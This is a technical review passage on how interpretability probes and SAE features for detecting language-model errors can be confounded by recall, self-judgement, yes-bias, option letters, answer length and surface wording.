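Page views, which involve no internal states, detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe. A probe's high score on these errors may therefore reflect little more than how rarely the name appeared in the model's training data. On associated hallucinations, page views are useless and the best probe reaches 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72). The activations therefore contain some information about these errors, but much less than about unassociated hallucinations.

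A contrast between correct and incorrect outputs that pools associated and unassociated hallucinations will mostly reflect the more common type. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated. Suppose a feature tracks only recall, with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.5 on associated ones. Its AUROC over all errors would be the weighted average, 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86. A researcher would probably call it an error feature, although it could not detect errors in which the model recalls the wrong thing.

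The proportions also depend on how popular the names in the questions are. Among the least popular names, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated hallucinations. Among the most popular names, the figures were 34% and 14%. A recall feature will therefore look better on a benchmark about obscure people than on one about famous people, whom users may ask about more often.

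Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

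### Errors that the model repeats

Another way to find errors that are firmly based in the model is to ask the same question repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. If the meaning varies at all, the error is inconsistent. This definition doesn't rely on measuring the model's internals, so self-consistent errors are not necessarily associated hallucinations, although the two probably overlap.

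Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions to build a separate test set for each of the two types of error, with equal numbers of errors in each. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, a popular detector that measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples, had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The AUROC could hardly have been higher, because these errors vary no more than the most stable correct answers.

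Probes did better because activations contain more than the variation between samples. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent ones. When they trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse, the AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.92 for inconsistent ones. These probes used activations from the end of the finished answer, so reading activations too early is not the only reason self-consistent errors are harder to detect.

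The mix of errors also changes as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 series, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on science questions became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A feature chosen on a small model's errors may therefore score well because it detects inconsistent errors, which make up a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

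### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A self-consistent error might mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact and failed to use it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by first testing what the model can answer. They collected six answers to each question, one made of the most probable tokens and five sampled. They counted the answer as known if all six were right and as unknown if none was. On TriviaQA, about 66% of the answers were known and about 30% unknown for their three models.

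They then put the known questions into different prompts, some asking for accuracy and others imitating ordinary users. The models now got 4% to 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

Simhi and colleagues combine this division with a second one, based on the model's certainty in the wrong answer:

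| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer known | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Answer unknown | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. A feature that tracks uncertainty would miss these errors.

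To check the split between known and unknown questions, they steered the models away from the average activation on wrong answers and towards the average on right ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The gap suggests that the two groups differ in what the model has stored. But six answers are a coarse test of knowledge. A model whose sampled answers to a question are right 90% of the time will get all five samples right 59% of the time, so the known group can include facts that the model recalls unreliably.

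Simhi and colleagues also found that linear probes detected confident errors on known questions nearly as well as they detected errors in general, while methods based on certainty did much worse. This result is more encouraging than those on associated hallucinations and self-consistent errors. The probes may work here because the correct fact is available to the model and leaves a trace in the activations even when the model gives another answer. In an associated hallucination, there may be no correct fact competing with the wrong answer.

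### Information from the question and from the answer

Cheang and colleagues' measurements at the name are taken from the prompt. Once the model has written an answer, a probe can also use information in that answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where the probe's signal comes from in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions.

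Researchers trained probes to predict correctness, then blocked attention from the key words of the question to everything after them. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and answer-anchored if it did not. They also ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions hardly changed for answer-anchored cases, but shifted by tens of percentage points for question-anchored ones.

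Question-anchored cases involved more popular names, and the models answered them more accurately. Luo and colleagues conclude that the truth signal depends on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it does not. Both they and Cheang and colleagues agree that stored knowledge shapes the signal. Cheang and colleagues explain the easy detection of unassociated hallucinations by the absence of recall, while Luo and colleagues point to answer patterns as a second source of evidence.

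However, the labels could produce part of this pattern by themselves. Blocking the question moved the probe's probabilities mainly in one direction. If the block makes the probe class most answers as wrong, its classification can change only for answers it previously classed as right, which will tend to be the accurate answers about popular names. An answer already classed as wrong would stay that way and count as answer-anchored, even if the probe had relied on the question. Luo and colleagues ran another test on correct answers only, swapping in key words from other questions. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the probe misclassifies some correct answers.

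The division is still useful for detection. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and weighted the two by a classifier's estimate of which group a case belonged to. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.812, while choosing between the two probes at random lowered it to 0.692. So a single correctness contrast seems to average over cases where different features are informative.

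### Separating correctness from self-judgement

Recall concerns how the model arrives at an answer. A feature may instead reflect the model's self-judgement, which is its own assessment of whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests this directly using cases where that assessment is wrong.

After a model answers, Lu asks it "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If $\ell$ is the log-probability of each reply, the probability of endorsement is

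$$p_{\text{judge}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}}}$$

An answer counts as endorsed if this is at least 0.7 and as rejected if it is at most 0.3. Lu discards the rest. Together with correctness, this gives four groups:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

In groups B and C, correctness and the model's self-judgement conflict. A feature should be higher in B than in C if it tracks correctness, and lower if it tracks self-judgement. Lu reads the activations at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict, so the request cannot affect them.

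If $\mu_A$ is the mean activation in group A, and so on, Lu defines three directions:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big]$$

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The self-judgement direction, $W_{\text{meta}}$, is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction, $W_{\text{truth}}$, is the difference between correct and wrong answers, computed in the same way for endorsed and rejected answers. The mixed direction, $W_{\text{mix}}$, is the difference between correct answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. It equals the sum of the other two directions, so we can't tell from its success which of them is responsible.

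Conflict cases can. Subtracting the third definition from the second gives $\mu_C - \mu_B = W_{\text{meta}} - W_{\text{truth}}$. The average gap between C and B along the mixed direction is therefore

$$(\mu_C - \mu_B)\cdot W_{\text{mix}} = \lVert W_{\text{meta}}\rVert^2 - \lVert W_{\text{truth}}\rVert^2$$

On the data used to define the directions, the mixed direction scores wrong but endorsed answers higher on average than correct but rejected ones if and only if self-judgement shifts the activations further than correctness does.

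Even the correctness direction can rank the conflict cases backwards. The average gap between B and C along it is $\lVert W_{\text{truth}}\rVert^2 - W_{\text{meta}}\cdot W_{\text{truth}}$, which is negative if the correctness direction overlaps strongly with a longer self-judgement direction. A direction found by comparing answers with the same verdict can therefore still reflect self-judgement.

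### What happened on the conflict cases

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered questions from two domains, eight times per question: 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers, and 17,856 requests to name the actor who played a given film character. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, drew one of each at random, and kept the pair only if the model gave a confident verdict on both. This left 362 to 2,775 questions per model and domain, with 249 to 2,146 conflict cases.

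Lu learned both directions in one domain and tested them on the conflict cases of the other to see which direction generalizes. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the layers from 40% to 80% of the way through each model.

| Model | Learned on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
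| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, from 0.167 to 0.441, and in seven the 95% interval lay entirely below 0.5. In the conflict cases, the model rejected every correct answer and accepted every incorrect one, so a direction's AUROC for correctness is 1 minus its AUROC for self-judgement. Llama's correctness direction scored 0.222 for correctness on films and therefore 0.778 for self-judgement, not far below the self-judgement direction's 0.823.

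Even within a single domain, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 on held-out questions in seven of eight tests. The exception was Llama on mathematics, where it scored 0.693, but that same direction fell to 0.222 on films. The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement in all eight within-domain tests.

The activations still appear to contain some information about correctness. Lu also analysed all four groups together, comparing answers to the same question to estimate how much correctness and self-judgement each contributed to a direction's score. After transfer, the correctness direction still scored correct answers higher when self-judgement was held constant. Its coefficient was between 0.10 and 0.23 for correctness and between 0.35 and 0.69 for self-judgement. When the two disagreed, the score usually followed self-judgement.

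Lu applied the directions to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, without further fitting, and the same pattern appeared. The self-judgement direction was above chance, and the correctness direction below it, in all 16 tests. Lu also asked for the verdict with the letters X and Y and averaged over both assignments of the letters. The self-judgement direction was still ahead in every test, so a preference for the word "Yes" can't explain the result on these benchmarks.

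### Why comparing answers to the same question did not help

It would be natural to blame question difficulty, since models are more likely to endorse answers to easy questions. But one of Lu's controls rules this out as the full explanation. It uses an ordinary difference in means between correct and wrong answers, with no self-judgement labels. Each of the $n$ questions contributes one correct answer, with activation $x_q^+$, and one wrong answer, with activation $x_q^-$, so

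$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q x_q^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_q x_q^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \left(x_q^+ - x_q^-\right)$$

The plain correctness contrast thus already compares answers to the same question, so anything the question adds equally to both activations, such as its difficulty, its topic or the familiarity of a name, cancels out. Yet in all eight transfers, the resulting direction tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

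The confound remains because a model can judge two answers to the same question differently. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct answers to the mathematics problems and 75% of its wrong ones. Self-judgement therefore still differs between correct and wrong answers after the effect of the question cancels out. If the effects of correctness and self-judgement are additive, the plain contrast for this model equals $W_{\text{truth}} + 0.18\,W_{\text{meta}}$, where 0.18 is the difference between the two endorsement rates.

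That leak cannot be the whole explanation, because the correctness direction gives the four groups equal weight and still ranks most conflict cases backwards. Coarse labels may also contribute, since endorsement probabilities of 0.71 and 0.99 both count as "endorsed". If correct answers tend to have higher probabilities within that group, comparing correct and wrong endorsed answers will still pick up self-judgement. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 did not weaken Lu's overall pattern, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

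Lu's result also suggests that when Orgad and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers to a question, the probe may have tracked the model's judgement of its answers rather than their correctness. Models endorse their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe that tracked only self-judgement would also have improved accuracy. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to check which answers the probe picks when the model's judgement is wrong.

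### How far the result extends

Lu's sample is deliberately limited to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and to pairs on which it gives two confident verdicts. For OLMo on mathematics, the confidence requirement removed 1,222 of 1,584 pairs. The results therefore show what the directions do when correctness and a confident verdict disagree, not how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, and larger models might represent correctness more distinctly.

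The directions are also simple differences between means. A nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained to separate correctness from self-judgement across all four groups, might do better. Lu did not intervene on the directions, so the experiment cannot show whether either direction affects the answer or the later verdict.

It is also unclear how well a yes-or-no reply measures anything like belief. Llama rejected two-thirds of its own correct answers about films in this sample, which may reflect a general tendency to answer "No" more than a judgement about each actor. Lu accepts that familiarity, fluency and response habits could all influence the reply.

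Self-judgement at least differs from the probability of the answer. Among the conflict cases about films, the correct answers that the models rejected tended to have higher probabilities than the wrong answers they endorsed. The self-judgement direction also remained ahead in all eight transfers after adjusting for probability and length.

This matters for Patel and colleagues' study of SAE latents, which separated correctness from output uncertainty and found that the two depend on partly different latents. They compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones, which kept uncertainty from being mistaken for incorrectness. But a model could still endorse its confident right answers more often than its confident wrong ones, so the latents selected this way may track self-judgement. Sorting the answers by correctness, confidence and self-judgement together would test this.

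### What one model knows and another does not

If features reflect recall or self-judgement, they should be partly specific to the model, because models differ in what they have stored. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions, which supports this for recall. They probed the model before it answered, so its judgement of its answer cannot explain the advantage. They found no similar advantage in mathematics, which also suggests recall, since success there depends less on having stored a particular fact.

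Tan and colleagues used the differences between models to detect errors. They gave one model's question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model's activations. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations scored 0.825 at detecting that model's self-consistent errors on science questions. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the size, scored 0.813 on the same answers, and the combination scored 0.845. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, its probe alone scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879.

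A smaller model would be unlikely to do so well if most of the signal about these errors existed only in the model that made them. The larger model's advantage probably comes from having learned more of the answers. If so, its probe measures whether an answer agrees with what the larger model has learned. This agreement is still not a measure of truth, but it helps detect errors because different models seldom make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

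## How much of the signal comes from the wording of the answer or a habit of saying yes?

Right and wrong answers also differ in visible ways. The wrong ones may be longer, break off early, or contain "yes" more often. A feature chosen by contrasting the two groups may track one of these properties.

### A model that answers yes every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. For each problem, the model had to answer YES or NO to whether a candidate conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest were foils that differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%.

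A linear probe on the model's activations did far better. The problems used 30 proof structures, each retold in 20 subject areas, and the researchers tested the probe on each structure after training it on the other 29. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976).

Suppose a researcher contrasted the correct and incorrect answers among these 1,200. Because every answer is YES, an answer is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid. The resulting feature would look like an excellent error detector, but it would only distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

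The contrast would also miss the cause of the errors, which is that something pushes the model towards YES on every problem. If that push is equally strong for right and wrong answers, it cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's.

A milder habit produces a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes":

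| True answer | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 475 right | 25 wrong |
| No | 300 wrong | 200 right |

The true answer is "no" for 300 of the 325 wrong answers (92%) and for 200 of the 675 right ones (30%). A feature that equals 1 whenever the true answer is "no" therefore predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.923 − 0.296)/2 ≈ 0.81. A feature that equals 1 whenever the model says "yes" has an AUROC of 0.61. If the model were equally accurate on questions whose true answer is "yes" and those whose true answer is "no", both features would score 0.5, which is chance.

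Comparing only questions with the same true answer doesn't solve this by itself. Among questions whose true answer is "no", every right answer is the word "no" and every wrong one is the word "yes", so a feature for the word would look like a perfect error feature. Lu's method for separating correctness from self-judgement also works here. It compares right and wrong answers separately for each true answer, then averages the two differences. This cancels the effects of both the true answer and the word if the effects are additive. The method needs examples of all four kinds in the table, but a model that always says yes provides only two.

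Survey researchers call the human tendency to agree with any assertion acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for it in models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favor "yes" and others strongly favor "no". A model that always said no would be wrong exactly when the true answer was yes, so contrasting its correct and incorrect outputs would select the same feature as in a model that always said yes, but with the opposite sign.

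### The margin and its threshold

The information about validity was also present in Qwen's output. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO:

$$m(x) = (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}})\cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's final activation for problem $x$, and $w_{\text{YES}}$ and $w_{\text{NO}}$ are the weights that turn it into the two logits. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES when the margin is above zero. Villuri and colleagues ranked the 1,200 problems by margin and obtained an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or training. Valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, so the model would answer YES to every problem.

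The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a conclusion needed a margin that far below average to get a NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold, $\tau$, on 29 of the proof structures and applied it to the remaining one. The fitted $\tau$ was about 2.93, and answering YES only when $m(x) > \tau$ raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked equally well.

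No threshold could do much better. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 would limit accuracy to about 80%.

Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.880 without the examples and 0.893 with them). A standard correction, which estimates the bias by putting a meaningless placeholder in the prompt, reached only 55.9% accuracy because the estimate depended heavily on the choice of placeholder.

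The researchers then tested five models while varying the wording of the question, the words for the two answers and their order. In the 90 versions that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The margin's AUROC varied much less than accuracy did, so most of a model's sensitivity to the prompt on this task came from its threshold.

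Larger Qwen models had little or no offset but made errors of another kind:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Those 113 make up about 62% of the answers counted as wrong. A correctness contrast on this model would mostly compare answers in the requested format with answers that were not in that format.

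### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), so some information may also be missing from the margin, but the gap shrinks to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) had earlier treated such gaps as a mismatch between two subspaces of the activations, one for knowledge and one for prediction, and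 reduced them by editing the activations. For the logic problems, most of the gap disappears without access to the activations.

The remaining gap still has some practical value. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 problems wrongly, and a probe trained on other proof structures gave the right verdict on 63.4% of them. These problems are a useful test because the model answers both yes and no, so a wrong answer no longer implies that the true answer is no.

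The 0.6-billion-parameter model had the offset even before any training that rewards agreeable answers. Its base version also answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4-billion-parameter base model had hardly any offset.

### Whether the foils give themselves away

A probe might distinguish foils by their wording, without using the premises. When Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises, the AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, and when they substituted the premises of another problem, it was 0.828. Much of the probe's signal therefore came from the conclusion alone. Negated conclusions were especially easy to detect without the premises (AUROC 0.933), presumably because a sentence such as "the build does not succeed" is an unusual way for a proof to end.

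Other foils are harder to recognise from their wording alone. A role swap exchanges who does what, so the foil is a grammatical sentence made of the same words. On these foils, the probe's AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it must have used the premises. On all 73 foils whose words matched the valid conclusion's, apart from a few grammatical endings, its AUROC was 0.897. The gap between the probe and the margin is harder to interpret, because the researchers trained only the probe on labels, so it could exploit any peculiarity of the foils' wording.

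The second task removes all cues in the wording. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model is asked whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the set of false positions is the same as the set of true ones. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

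On the maze task, Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so Villuri and colleagues classify information about the endpoint as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so some of this information is concealed. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the margin reached 0.799, and a new threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. These results show that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. However, "absent" only means that a linear probe found almost nothing, and a more complex classifier might have found more.

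### Option letters

A similar bias occurs in multiple-choice questions, where many models choose certain letters or positions too often. If a model is biased toward A, then A will be more common among its wrong answers than among its right ones, so a feature for the letter A will help to separate the two.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimated each model's letter preferences from 5% of the questions, then examined answers that changed when the options were reordered. These answers tended towards the preferred letters (cosine similarity 0.87, compared with −0.10 after shuffling the letters of the estimated preference). Correcting for the preference reduced this tendency but left the number of changed answers nearly the same, so letter preference better explains which letter a model switches to than why its answer changes.

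An option's letter usually matches its position, since A comes first. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) separated the two for 400 legal questions. It showed three models the options without the question and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. In this test, the models' preference was mainly for a position and secondarily for a letter.

Whether a feature reflects the chosen option or its letter depends partly on where the researcher reads it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which of four options the model would choose on school science questions. They then tested the same probes after reassigning the letters without reordering the options' texts. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes still identified the position of the chosen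 text but not its new letter. In the late layers, just before the answer, they identified the letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and later finds its letter.

To test whether the signals a probe reads affect the answer, researchers copied that part of the activation from one prompt into another in which the correct answer had a different letter. Copying it just after the last option hardly moved the model towards the first prompt's letter, but copying it at the opening bracket just before the answer made the model switch fully to that letter. A contrast at that bracket is therefore likely to find features that affect the output, but they may be features for letters.

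Information about individual options does affect the choice earlier on. A second probe, which reads the line break after each option, predicts whether the model will choose that option. When Wong and colleagues transferred its readings to the options that carried the original letters, Llama moved 75% to 87% of the way back to its original answer, and Qwen moved 38% to 45%. Transferring them to the options with the original text recovered at most 5%. They take this as evidence that the signal is tied to the letter. But the option with the original text was still correct and should already have had a high reading, so copying a high reading there would change little whether or not the signal is tied to the letter.

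Errors can also arise in the second stage. Villuri and colleagues asked the model to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, so the model sorted the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters. Changing the threshold can't fix this because the ranking is reversed. This is a good reason to average over both assignments of the letters, as Lu did when asking models to judge their answers.

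### What a written answer gives away

When a model writes its answer freely, right and wrong answers can differ in far more of their text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems and trained probes to predict whether each was correct. For comparison, they built a surface baseline from ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and whether it looked complete.

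The first set of labels marked whether each answer contained the expected keywords. In transfer tests, a surface baseline using only visible features of the text had an AUROC of 0.870, and the probe had 0.856. Two strong language models then relabeled the answers, agreeing with each other at least 99% of the time. On these new labels, for the 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe scored 0.818 and 0.837. Adding activations to the visible features did not help. The tested models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise from the text alone.

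The relabeling reduced the share of answers labeled strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that the keyword method had marked correct were wrong by the stricter standard. Like labels based on word overlap, keyword labels can make an internal signal of correctness appear where there is none, because a probe can predict them from the text without detecting correctness. Testing on new problems does not expose the mistake, because the same keyword rule produces the labels there too.

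Probes that read activations before the answer began did no better. Under transfer, a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises, the depth of the proof and the length of the prompt, beat all of them. Villuri and colleagues argue that freely written answers cannot show that a model has information beyond what it writes, because the visible text already accounts for the probe's success. They do not conclude that the activations contain nothing more.

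A limit on answer length can also distort labels. Kirin trained probes on GSM8K solutions limited to 224 tokens. In a check on 600 other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers with a readable result were correct. Most of the original "errors" were probably solutions cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on them would partly learn which solutions run long. On the original problems, length and token probabilities together had an AUROC of 0.731, close to the 0.745 of the activations. Combining all three raised it to 0.797, so the activations did add information, but with these labels it may not be information about mathematical mistakes.

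Some detectors seem to measure length almost directly. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Eigenscore, which uses activations to measure how much a model's sampled answers vary, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For Mistral, the length of one answer detected errors as well as Eigenscore did (0.693 against 0.694), even with a language model as judge. For Llama, Eigenscore was clearly better (0.747 against 0.671). Santilli and colleagues found length less useful: it was competitive with real detectors when labels depended on overlapping words, but ranked last when language models did the labelling. Length probably carries some information about errors, with the amount depending on the task and the model.

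An internal detector can also work well among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length, and its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. The AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 outputs. Length cannot explain a result like this, although other visible features might.

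### Features that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested directly whether contrasts select features for particular words. They compared reasoning with non-reasoning text rather than right with wrong answers, so the percentages below are not measurements of error features, but the selection method is much the same. For each of thousands of SAE latents, they took the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest $d$.

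For each of these latents, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. A latent that detects reasoning should not activate on a "therefore" inserted into a recipe. In the main experiments, on three models, the inserted tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents by at least $d = 0.2$, a small effect, and of 23% to 66% by at least $d = 0.8$, a large one. The effect was weaker in two models from the older Gemma-2 family, where 43% to 56% of latents passed the lower threshold and at most 8% passed the higher one. The full study covers 22 combinations of model, layer, data and ranking method.

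The researchers examined 248 of the latents from the main experiments that had not responded to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and wrote counterexamples, including non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning text that should not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to a formal academic style.

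The standard is strict because a latent fails if it responds to both reasoning and a phrase that often accompanies reasoning, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. No latent passed anywhere, so we can't tell how a genuine reasoning feature would have fared. The results also cover only single latents, and a group of them might represent reasoning together.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favor such cues. They describe an activation during reasoning as

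$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The autoencoder looks for a code $z$ that minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions, and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $z$. When the directions are perpendicular, the best code shrinks each coordinate of $h$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is in one coordinate of size $a$, which usually stays nonzero. The other coordinates each have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so when $k$ is large, nearly all fall below the cutoff.

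For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cutoff is then 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so only about 5% of them exceed the cutoff, and together they keep about 1% of their squared size. The cue and the varied part were equally large at first, but a contrast between latents would find almost only the cue.

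The derivation also applies to behaviors other than reasoning. If errors take many forms but often come with the same hedging phrase, an autoencoder would favor the phrase in the same way. The calculation shows how the bias could arise but not how large it is, because real autoencoders learn their directions from data, and those directions are seldom perpendicular.

Probes on whole activations avoid this sparsity penalty and can sometimes classify text correctly despite misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to classify which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests written to contain deceptive cues. The probes were right 79% of the time about the property each request was designed to disguise, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. This task is very different from error detection,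 but the result shows that activations can contain more information than surface baselines extract from the same text.

### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

Signals for truth may depend on wording too. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and altered them by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them in the manner of "Much to learn, you still have." They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

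$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

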